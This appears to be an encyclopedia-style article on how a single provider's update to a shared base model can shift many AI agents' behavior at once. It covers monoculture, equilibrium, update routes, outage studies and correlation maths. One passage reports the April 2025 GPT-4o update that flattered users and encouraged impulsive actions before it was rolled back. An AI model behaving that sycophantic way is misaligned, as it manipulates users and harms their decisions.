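# Correlated behavior shifts when many AI agents share one updated base model

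## Agents, base models, updates and equilibria

A correlated behavior shift occurs when many artificial intelligence (AI) agents change how they act at the same time because the company behind their shared underlying model has changed it. If the purchasing software of ten thousand shops becomes more cautious overnight, suppliers may find that demand has shifted across a whole trade, and habits based on the old behavior may stop making sense. Hardly anyone but the owner would notice the same change at a single shop. Whether one model change can have such a large effect depends on how companies distribute their models, how language models behave, and how markets and conventions respond when many participants change together.

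### What runs underneath an agent

A base model is the trained model on which an agent runs. Today it is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text, which lets it answer questions, write code or fill in order forms. The company that trains or serves the model is its provider. An agent is a system that uses a base model to choose and carry out actions for a person or a firm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a language model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory and ways to exchange messages. The scaffolding gathers current facts, such as a stock level and a supplier's quote, and sends them to the base model with the owner's standing instructions, called the prompt. It then carries out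 the action named in the model's reply and includes the result in the next request.

A bakery and a freight broker can therefore own agents with different prompts, data and tools. Both agents may still send their requests to the same model, along with thousands of others whose owners don't know each other. Reid and colleagues consider a single base model normal within an organization, since making agents different costs money and gives up the convenience of a standard. Their analysis covers agents that one organization configures and controls. It leaves competitive markets to future work, and these are harder to analyze because nobody controls all the agents.

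An update is any change by the provider that alters how the served model behaves, whether or not the provider announces it. The provider might replace the model with a newly trained version, train the existing version further, add a filter on its answers, or change the system prompt, which is the text a provider places ahead of everything a user writes. The wording of a system prompt can matter a good deal. Reid and colleagues mention Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose system prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect. An owner who rewrites the prompt of a single agent may change that agent just as much, but a provider's edit affects every agent that uses the model.

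### How far the comparison with a single crop goes

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. Software researchers took the word "monoculture" from biology, where it means a population made up of a single organism, which one pathogen can wipe out. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a workshop report for the US Air Force, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008) defined a software monoculture as an environment in which most systems run apparently identical components and so share the same vulnerabilities.

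American corn is the textbook case of failure through a shared component. Through the 1960s, breeders worked an inherited type of cytoplasm called Tcms into their best lines, and by 1970 almost all hybrid corn in the United States carried it. That left the crop highly vulnerable to a previously unknown race of fungus, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. The epidemic of 1970 and 1971 cut the yield by 15 percent and cost more than a billion dollars at the time, according to *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application*. The farms had different owners, soils and weather, but those differences didn't help much because the component that failed was the same everywhere. Agents that differ in other ways can likewise share a weakness through their base model. In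 hiring and lending, a shared component can also produce what researchers call outcome homogenization, where one person gets the same answer from many separate firms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses the term "component sharing hypothesis" for the idea that a common foundation model is enough to cause this.

Agents that share a base model are less uniform than a corn crop, though. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had earlier helped to warn about Microsoft's dominance, finds three faults in the comparison between software and crops. First, computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls and patches, which is why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety costs money and requires expertise. Third, a little variety adds almost no protection.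 South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, but a firm that runs two operating systems is hardly safer than a firm that runs one. Differences in agents' prompts, data and tools provide some of the same protection as different firewalls and patches. But if three providers serve nearly all the agents, Schneier's third point implies that the variety among base models is probably too small to help much.

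Uniformity also has benefits. Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops, arguing that experts can get one configuration right while a diverse fleet will always contain some badly configured machines. They wanted the Air Force to add artificial variety inside the programs to defend against attacks on the software itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against arguing from a quick analogy with agriculture and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They observe that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcome than when dozens do. Similarly, while a farmer cannot replant a failed crop in midsummer, a provider can withdraw a bad update for everyone in one step.

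The crop comparison is also too mild, because a monoculture can do harm even when there is no shock and the shared algorithm works properly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this in a model where two firms hire from one pool of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or by a shared algorithm that is more accurate. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together make worse hires than if both had relied on their own judgment. This happens because the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from a ranking the first firm has already used, whereas its own ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

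The most important difference between the corn epidemic and a model update is what changes. In the epidemic, a new fungus attacked plants that had stayed the same, whereas an update changes every agent that uses the base model while their surroundings stay the same. Because the change comes from a single source, it doesn't have to spread from one agent to another. Even a more accurate or more careful version can upset the expectations of everyone who had adjusted to the old one.

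Some writers use "monoculture" more broadly, for models that resemble each other even though different companies made them. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how independent models are assumed to behave and on which models and questions are compared. Similarity across companies also differs from similarity that one company can change by updating a shared base model, because rival models may make the same mistakes for years without ever changing on the same day.

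### Equilibrium, and why the test moves one player at a time

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the standard example of a coordination problem, in which people can match their actions in several ways and care mostly that they match. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. In each cell, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

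| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left is as good as right, provided that both drivers choose it. Once everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left alone only gets into an accident, so everyone stays. An equilibrium is a pattern of this sort: no single participant gains by departing from it alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition that economists still use. Write s for the full list of strategies, one for each player, and pᵢ(s) for what player i receives. The list is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative rᵢ open to that player,

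pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ),

where (s; rᵢ) is the same list with rᵢ in place of player i's own entry and nothing else different. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium. The road has one on each side.

The test changes one player's choice at a time because Nash's theory assumes that there are no coalitions and that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. Each player can therefore consider only what would happen if they changed their own choice while everyone else kept theirs. This is reasonable for human drivers, because one driver who feels like trying the left side of the road has no reason to think that the others feel the same. The philosopher David Lewis built the same limit into his analysis of social conventions, in which people prefer general conformity on the condition that at least all but one of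 them conform (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007).

Yet whole populations sometimes change their behavior together. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No Swede could have gained by switching alone, and about 83 percent of voters had opposed the change in a 1955 referendum. The state moved everybody at the same hour, and accidents fell at first. When many participants change their behavior at the same moment, they make a joint deviation. Nash's condition does not rule out joint deviations that benefit the participants or do great damage. Sweden's went well because all drivers switched together. If only half had switched that morning, the roads would have been far worse than under either rule, at least until enough drivers had switched to make it worthwhile for the rest to follow. The share at which this happens is called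 the tipping threshold.

An update to a shared base model resembles Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, but without a law, an announced date or a public campaign, and it changes only the agents built on that model. Nash's theory of non-cooperative games assumes that players act independently, without forming coalitions or communicating. The agents have done neither, so that part of the assumption can still hold, but their changes aren't independent because the same update caused them all. The old pattern of behavior is still an equilibrium, since the test is whether any agent would gain by changing alone, not what happens when many change at once.

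### Copying, common news and a common model

When many participants act alike, they are often said to be herding, but the word covers behavior with importantly different causes. A line of cars slows down because each driver sees the brake lights ahead. This is copying, and it requires some way for one participant to observe another. Cars at a crossing stop because the signal has turned red, and their drivers need to watch only the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the traffic signal as a case of correlated equilibrium, a concept of the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which players tie their actions to a shared random signal and none of them gains by ignoring it. Cars can also behave alike because they share something internal. For example, all the cars of one manufacturer might brake for a certain kind of shadow, even on different roads in different towns, with no other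 car in sight and no signal to obey.

Reid and colleagues distinguish "conformity bias" from failures caused by a shared base model. In conformity bias, one agent states an error, others accept and repeat it, and their agreement grows firmer with each message, although none of them had much reason for confidence at the start. Failures caused by a shared base model are already present in how the system is set up. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents tuned from one model all miss the same new scheme because the base model misreads a certain turn of phrase, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

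*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared the choices of language models and people in simple games. It reports that the models' choices were much more uniform, even when nobody had an incentive to agree or disagree. The paper calls this baseline similarity primary monoculture and contrasts it with strategic monoculture, which arises when payoffs reward agreement. When the payoffs rewarded being different, people were far better than the models at making different choices.

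A shared model is the only one of these causes that needs neither communication nor a common event. An update is itself an event, but it changes how agents react to everything else without their having to learn of it or react to it. Cutting the channels between agents stops copying, and releasing news in stages would weaken a common reaction to it, but neither reduces the correlation that comes from a shared model. Because any of these causes could make everyone in a market sell at once, the selling alone does not show which one was responsible. The causes can also combine, as when agents on one model push a price down and the lower price is news to all the others.

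### From an update to a broken market

An update can break a market or a convention only if all four of these conditions hold: the change reaches many agents, the agents are alike in the relevant way, the new version behaves differently at the task in question, and the interaction between participants amplifies the shift or at least fails to absorb it.

An update initially reaches only some of the agents in a market, because some run on other providers' models and some owners practice version pinning, which means staying on one dated version until the provider retires it. If a provider serves 40 percent of market participants and half of those are pinned to an older version, the update reaches 20 percent of the market on the first day. If prompts and data keep half of these agents behaving as they did before, behavior changes in 10 percent of the market, which may or may not be enough to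 matter.

An update affects a group of agents through the common shift, the part of the change in behavior that is the same for every agent on the updated model. Very similar agents may have no common shift in their purchasing, for example if the update improved only the model's poetry. Agents may also change a great deal but in different directions, which produces little common shift. Suppose an update raises every agent's daily order by 1 unit, while each order also varies by about 10 units for reasons specific to that agent. Someone watching a single agent won't see the shift. Across 10,000 agents, however, the individual variations largely cancel if they are independent, and their average is typically only about 0.1 units from zero, while the common shift still raises the average order by 1 unit. A shift too small for any owner to notice can therefore be the largest change in the market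 that day.

A market can absorb a shift in agents' behavior or amplify it. If agents suddenly bid less for freight, the price falls and other buyers may step in, which absorbs most of the change. If those buyers instead take the falling price as a reason to wait, it falls further. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do. On the first day, the agents' agreement was as extreme as one would expect from studies with a fixed environment. Whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. The agents behaved alike because many shippers used language models, not because a model was updated, so the result is evidence about how a market responds to correlated behavior but not about whether an update causes it. Research has gone furthest on the similarity between models.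 Gradient Institute says the collapse of groups of similar agents was still largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025, and the evidence it lists since then is about models that make the same mistakes, not about markets that move because a provider changed a model.

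## How one provider's change reaches many agents at once

A bakery's ordering agent gets its answers from the provider's server, so the provider can change those answers without touching anything the bakery owns. How many other agents change too, and how soon, depends on the route the change takes. Version pinning blocks only some routes. Some owners also fine-tune a base model, training it further on their own examples to get a private version, which protects them in some of the same cases.

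### A name that points to a newer version

An agent's software sends requests to the base model through an application programming interface (API), and each request specifies a model by name. Some names contain a date and always refer to the same version. For other names, the provider chooses the version and can change it. In October 2024, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May 2024 version to its August 2024 version. Agents that requested "gpt-4o" then got the August version, even though their owners hadn't changed any code, while agents that requested the dated May version stayed on it.

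When a provider points a plain model name at a new version, the change spreads quickly, because each agent using that name gets the new version with its next request. This affects every owner who left the plain name in place, probably including many who pay little attention to model versions. Pinning an agent to a dated version prevents the switch. Fine-tuning also prevents it, because a fine-tuned model is built from one dated version and has its own name.

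People who use a provider's own application have much less choice. OpenAI began to roll out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Late on Sunday, 27 April, the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

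Everyone who relied on GPT-4o in ChatGPT therefore went through the same two shifts within a week, first into the new behavior and then out of it. Anyone who adjusted quickly to the first would have had to adjust again. Developers whose agents requested a dated version of GPT-4o through the API had no reason to notice either shift. The case is good evidence that one provider's change can reach many users quickly, but it is weak evidence about markets, since most of those affected were people chatting with the model rather than agents with money to spend.

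### Changes underneath a fixed version

A dated model name fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not the text, filters and other systems around them. An edit to a chatbot's system prompt can take effect with the next conversation, but it mostly affects only the provider's own application, because agents that call the API usually use their own prompts. Filters can affect more agents, because a provider can place the same filter in front of every version it serves. If it makes that filter stricter, the change applies to pinned and fine-tuned models too. This matters little in most trades, since a filter for requests about weapons will almost never block an order for flour.

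Serving software, the programs that spread requests over many servers and turn the model's calculations into text, is the least visible route. In August 2025 some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, complained that its answers had become worse, although the model names had not changed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three separate faults. The first, starting on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. The second, starting on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a flaw in a compiler, the program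 that translates code into instructions for the chips, and could make the software discard the most probable next word.

Pinning a model version didn't help here, because the fault was in the servers. The effect depended on where an agent's owner bought access. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells Claude, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 percent, while on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent. Two agents on the same base model could therefore have been affected quite differently in August.

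These faults were also a weak example of a correlated shift, because they affected only some requests and errors such as stray Thai characters don't push ten thousand purchasing agents in one direction. Across the whole market, they would look like extra noise. A serving fault that made every answer a little more cautious would push the agents in the same direction and be harder to catch. Anthropic's faults took weeks to find even though some of them produced visible nonsense. The routing fault was a month old when Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform.

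### Forced retirement of an old version

Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model version, after which requests to that version fail. An agent's owner can test the replacement and move early. But owners who wait all face the same deadline, and the longer a version has been popular, the more of them there may be. Pinning agents to a version can therefore turn many small, scattered changes into one large one. The common shift is smaller if many owners switch to a different provider's model.

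Fine-tuning a model doesn't protect it from retirement if it runs on the provider's machines. When OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would shut down its older GPT-3 models the following January, it told customers with fine-tuned versions that they would have to fine-tune replacements. OpenAI would automatically switch customers who used the original models under their plain names to new models on the day of the shutdown. Only owners who run an openly published model on their own hardware can keep it for as long as they like.

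A provider can also retire a model in some products and keep it in others. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5.5 in October 2026 covers ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, but not the API. Users of the two applications have to switch together, while developers who call GPT-5.5 through the API can keep using it. This splits one joint switch into at least two, so fewer users switch at once. For some time, people and programs that nominally used the same model in September will behave differently, and someone who uses ChatGPT to predict what an API agent will do may predict badly.

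### Sudden withdrawal and outages

When a provider withdraws a model without notice, owners have no time to test a replacement. Claude Fable 5 was suspended soon after its launch in June 2026, and a suspension this early mainly affects owners who adopt new models quickly. Slower adopters who were still pinned to an older Claude model could keep using it.

Governments can also withdraw a model. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 8.7 percent worse during the ban. Investors evidently thought access was valuable to these firms, but share prices don't show how the firms' daily work changed.

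Outages are far more common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled the fullest record, a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026, drawn from status pages, company postmortems and user reports. Among the 17 companies that train and serve their own foundation models, Wu counts 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day. OpenAI had 175 of these, averaging about five hours, and Anthropic had 303, averaging just under three. At least one of the 17 companies had such a disruption about 14 percent of the time during the 15,600 hours that Wu's market analysis covers.

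Among outages for which a company gave a cause, 20 percent came from deliberate changes by providers, either deployments or configuration changes. Another 27 percent came from a cloud company the provider depended on. These shares rest on a small and perhaps unusual group, because 95 percent of the status reports gave no root cause.

Outages seem to be growing more frequent, but it is hard to say by how much. Ookla, which collects users' complaints about online services, counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the United States, it found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for 2. However, Ookla calculated each median over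 the whole period, so a service whose audience grew quickly would exceed the threshold more easily toward the end, even if it had not become less reliable.

An outage affects every agent that needs the failed service at that moment, usually within minutes, and neither pinning nor fine-tuning helps. Owners can keep their agents from stopping by setting up a fallback, an instruction to send requests to another provider when the first fails. The agents then run on a different base model, which behaves differently. If thousands of owners in a market have chosen the same second provider, an outage at the first shifts their agents' behavior together, much as an update would. The shift may be larger than one from an update, since two companies' models can differ more than two versions of one model.

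### How concentrated the use of models is

The reach of any of these changes depends on how many agents one provider serves. He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, cites a count that gave ChatGPT 77 percent of traffic to the 60 leading generative AI tools in April 2025. A more recent figure comes from a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that the three services it studied, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, account for nearly 80 percent of language model use. The two figures measure different things, so they don't imply that ChatGPT's share has fallen sharply.

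Neither figure is a count of agents. A purchasing agent calls an API thousands of times a day and never visits a website, and its owner may have chosen a provider for price or speed rather than the chatbot's fame. The figures make it plausible that one provider serves a large share of the agents in some market, but they can't establish this for any particular market. They also overstate the reach of a single update, because the large providers sell several models and seldom change them all at once.

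Intermediaries have the opposite effect. A firm may buy software from a small company it regards as independent, even though that company sends the work to one of the big providers. When an outage hit ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini at about the same time, the programming tool Cursor also had trouble almost at once because it depends on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, according to Tothemaonline's *Μπλακ άουτ σε υπηρεσίες AI*. The Greek site suggested a common cause in cloud or internet infrastructure but offered no proof. Simultaneous failures can also be unrelated. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok September 3 Outage Wasn't Caused by Astra* (2026) described three separate outages when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on 3 September 2026. Even if rival providers share a cloud company, a failure there can stop all their models at once but can't change how they behave, for example by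 making them all more cautious.

### ChatGPT outages as natural experiments

If many traders rely on one model, trading should change when that model becomes unavailable. Providers rarely plan outages and have no reason to time them to the stock market, so economists can treat them as natural experiments, roughly equivalent to switching off access at random. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) were the first to do this for American shares, in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* They found eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, a report from the researchers' university.

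Investors seem to have been reading the model's analysis before they traded. A marked decline in volume began about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed, whereas volume would probably have dropped at once if the model had been placing orders itself. The decline was also sharper for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect was stronger where institutions that trade often held more of the shares, so it did not come only from amateurs using the chatbot.

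A study by He examines small investors. It uses 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with New York trading hours and lasted about 101 minutes on average. For each stock, it compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time on the five preceding trading days. This controls for differences between companies and for the daily pattern of trading. The study identifies small investors' orders by their prices, because American brokers often execute such orders away from the exchanges at a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. In about 1.56 million observations of 2,340 stocks, small investors' trading volume was 5.6 percent lower during outages, and their number of trades was 6.3 percent lower. The drop remains when the study excludes days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test that shifts each outage a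 day earlier finds no significant effect.

He argues more broadly that ChatGPT makes investors think alike. If it does, stock prices should move together less when it is down. One measure of this is the largest share of the variation in many stocks' returns that a single common movement, called the first principal component, can explain. Within industries, that share was 20.8 percent for five-minute returns at normal times and 14.1 percent during outages. Across the whole market, it was 5.6 percentage points lower during outages. Volatility also fell, by 27.5 percent for the part common to the whole market and 12.1 percent for the part specific to each firm. He concludes that ChatGPT turns investors' separate mistakes, which would normally cancel out, into a common error that nobody can avoid by holding many stocks.

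The evidence for similar trading is weaker than the evidence for similar prices. If access to ChatGPT led small investors to trade in the same direction, their orders should have become more balanced between buying and selling during outages, but He finds no significant change in that balance. The balance did vary more from one interval to the next, which He interprets as the return of individual disagreement. He also argues that the synchronized selling was an overreaction, because at normal times heavy selling by small investors predicted lower prices within minutes and a recovery within three to five days. The recovery was smaller after selling during outages, as this argument requires, but the difference is only borderline significant, and purchases show no such pattern. He had no data on who used ChatGPT or what answers they received.

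Both He and Cheng and colleagues found that prices moved less in response to trades during outages and that volatility fell, but they interpret this differently. He sees it as an improvement, because less correlated error was entering the market. Cheng and colleagues take it as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, and they find that trading assisted by generative AI makes prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which both can be right, because wider use of language models adds both information and correlated errors to the market, so efficiency first rises with adoption and later falls. The paper's outage data suggest that prices took in news more slowly when ChatGPT was down, which supports Cheng and colleagues on that point. Evidence from Italy's ban is also hard to square with He's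 account. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025), whom He cites, found that the correlation across investors' holdings rose during the ban, whereas we would expect it to fall if investors had lost a shared source of opinion.

An outage can help estimate how much trading depends on a shared model, but not what would happen if the model's behavior changed. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 shares traded in a stock depend on ChatGPT's advice, with 60 bought and 40 sold, for a net demand of 20. An outage that stopped all of these trades would reduce volume by 10 percent and net demand by 20. If an update instead made the advice more pessimistic, so that the same investors bought 30 and sold 70, volume would stay the same but net demand would fall by 60, three times as much as in the outage. An update that changed only the model's tone would affect neither volume nor net demand. The effect of an update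 can therefore be larger or smaller than that of an outage. Even as an estimate of dependence, the outage figure is probably somewhat low, because some investors will have switched to a rival service or relied on answers they already had. Fewer would think of switching after an update, since it produces no error message.

The study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic can better account for switching because it separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several providers at once. According to LeCompte, it covers March 2023 to November 2025 and concentrates on outages that coincided with company news and lasted past the market's close. It compares each stock's daily return with that of a portfolio of similar stocks. If investors move to Claude when ChatGPT fails, a failure at one provider should matter much less than a failure at several. Switching also matters for the risk from updates,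 because investors who already consult two models are less exposed to a change in either.

Cryptocurrency markets let researchers come closer to studying software that trades by itself. *Does generative AI enhance liquidity of cryptocurrency markets?* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026) combines a theoretical model with evidence from ChatGPT outages. Wu counts it among several studies that rely on one or two providers and don't classify the causes of outages, and built the larger registry partly to fill that gap. Wu asked at which point trading programs need a language model. On the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can see both when an operator releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade. Wu followed 8,997 operators whose programs profit from price gaps between exchanges, from placing orders around other people's, or from closing out loans that have gone bad.

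An eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI cut the number of operators releasing new trading programs to 0.67 of its usual level on the same day and 0.66 two days later. On the third day it rose to 1.23, though that figure alone could be chance. The same operators' total contract releases, most of them unrelated to trading, stayed close to normal. Trading did too, with programs that exploit price gaps running at 0.99 of their usual rate during outages, give or take about 3 percentage points. Loan closures were well below normal in most of Wu's comparisons, but they depend on bursts of price movement and already looked low in some of the hours before the outages. Wu does not explain the shortfall.

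Operators use the language model to write trading programs that then run without it, partly because the model is too slow to use for each trade. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds, and a winning program decides within milliseconds, while a language model in the cloud takes several seconds to answer. A model update would therefore reach this market as new code, released over days or weeks as operators finish their work. Programs already running would trade as before until someone replaced them. By contrast, a purchasing agent that asks its base model what to do each morning could change its behavior the first morning after an update.

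## How alike agents on the same model behave

A wholesaler who supplies a thousand bakeries doesn't need to predict each bakery's order. If some order more than usual and others less for unrelated reasons, the total will hardly vary. But if the bakeries order through AI agents that share a base model, the agents may all order too much on the same morning, and having many customers won't keep the wholesaler from running out of flour. The risk depends on how often the agents depart from their usual orders together.

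### Why adding agents may not steady the average

Suppose N agents each choose an action every day, such as the size of an order, and each agent's action has variance σ², the average squared distance from its usual action. The correlation between two agents is 1 if they always depart from their usual actions by the same amount in the same direction, and 0 if one agent's departures don't help predict the other's. If ρ is the average correlation over all pairs, the average covariance of a pair is ρσ².

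The variance of a sum is the sum of all the agents' variances plus the covariance of every agent with every other. That makes N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing the sum by N gives the average action, and this divides the variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks toward zero as N grows. The second term, ρσ², is the variance floor, the part of the variation that remains however many agents there are. With σ² = 1, the variance of the average comes to:

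| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **10 agents** | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| **1,000 agents** | 0.001 | 0.3007 |

Increasing the number of independent agents from ten to a thousand cuts the variance of their average behavior to a hundredth. If the correlation between agents is 0.3, the same increase cuts it by less than a fifth, and the average of the thousand agents varies about as much as the average of three or four independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.02, too small to notice when comparing two agents, gives the average of a thousand agents about 21 times the variance it would have if they were independent. This variation isn't always a fault. For example, agents may all order more heating oil before a cold week because they have read the same correct forecast.

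*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of small language models on questions with one true and one false answer. In a simulated betting market, the errors of copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of about 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. This equivalent number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies. Traders who follow the market price may make the same errors, but when copies of four models answered alone, their errors still had an average correlation of 0.68. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation, and the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

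Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimization, a late training stage in which a model learns to favor the preferred of two answers. In Tulu 3, an open model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. An update that adds such training could therefore make agents more alike even if their average behavior stayed the same.

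### Acting alike and changing alike

The correlation ρ describes agents that run on one version of a model. For an update, it matters more whether the agents change in the same direction. Write Δᵢ for the change in agent i's usual action:

Δᵢ = c + eᵢ.

Here c is the common shift, and eᵢ is a remainder that is zero on average and comes from the agent's own prompt, data and tools. The average change across N agents is

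c + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N.

If the remainders are uncorrelated and each has variance τ², the second part has variance τ²/N, so it is close to zero in a large market, but averaging does not reduce c. Remainders may be correlated within a group. If a hundred bakeries bought their agents from the same software company and so share a prompt, they will have a common shift in addition to c. That shift will average out across the market only if there are many such companies.

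An update may cause no common shift even in agents that act alike, for example if it improves only the model's poetry and the agents order supplies. Agents whose behavior is uncorrelated can also shift together. Suppose a thousand agents place daily orders that are uncorrelated with one another, and an update adds two sacks to every order. The orders remain uncorrelated, but total demand rises by 2,000 sacks a day.

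The usual way to check an update doesn't reveal the shift that agents share. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, recommends sending the same requests to the old and new versions of a system and counting how often the outcome differs, such as when the new version refuses a request the old one answered. This count is useful to the owner of one system, but it ignores the direction of the changes, so it would be just as high if the changes at different firms canceled out as if they added up.

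How alike agents behave at one time is still a clue to what an update might do. If they act alike because they all fall back on the base model's defaults, changing those defaults will probably shift them together. If they act alike because the task has only one sensible answer, such as ordering flour when the bin is empty, a new version will probably give that answer too. Agreement on matters of taste is therefore a stronger sign that an update could shift the agents together than agreement on matters of fact.

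No study seems to have updated the base model under many separately run agents and measured how far their changes agree. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) comes closest. It reports how well models met various requirements before and after updates, separately for each prompt. One update, from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, reached everyone who requested plain "gpt-4o" that October. On average, the August version was 48 percent less likely to produce text that is easy to skim and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support. These averages over prompts estimate the common shift, although the prompts came from a test, not from agents working in different firms. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't mention as for those it did, which suggests that the common shift is largest where owners have left a choice to the model.

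Two other studies each capture part of the common shift. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score the same American policies every day for a month. Two of the five were Claude Opus 5 at different effort settings, and both became markedly more neutral on the same five days in the week before Anthropic released the model's successor. Only these two configurations shared the model, so the study shows a common shift in a very small group. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared versions of models that grade school essays, and all five version changes moved the average score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Each of these shifts was common to many essays marked by one grader, and schools that word their marking instructions differently might not all see it. When Sunkavalli reworded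 the instructions, the ranking of the models from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed a good deal in English (0.56).

### Copies that try to match and copies that try to differ

The evidence on how alike copies are at a single point in time is much better. For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, a team at Pennsylvania State University asked 301 Americans and 16 language models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, participants earned a reward only if their answer matched a randomly chosen participant's, and in the divergence treatment only if it differed. People could win a dollar, while the models' prompts only mentioned a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times in each treatment,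 with no memory of its other answers.

The researchers measured the agreement rate, the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. The table shows this rate as a percentage, averaged over the 12 categories.

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14 | 31 | 3.5 |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| **Two different models** | 37 | 53 | 9 |

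Copies of one model are therefore far better than people at matching each other's answers, and far worse at giving different ones. The models did respond to the reward. The number 1 made up 6 percent of their answers when they could name any positive number, but 79 percent when they had to match. When they had to differ, they chose unusual answers, but often the same ones. About a third of their letters were Q, while the most popular letter among people given the same task was A, at 7 percent.

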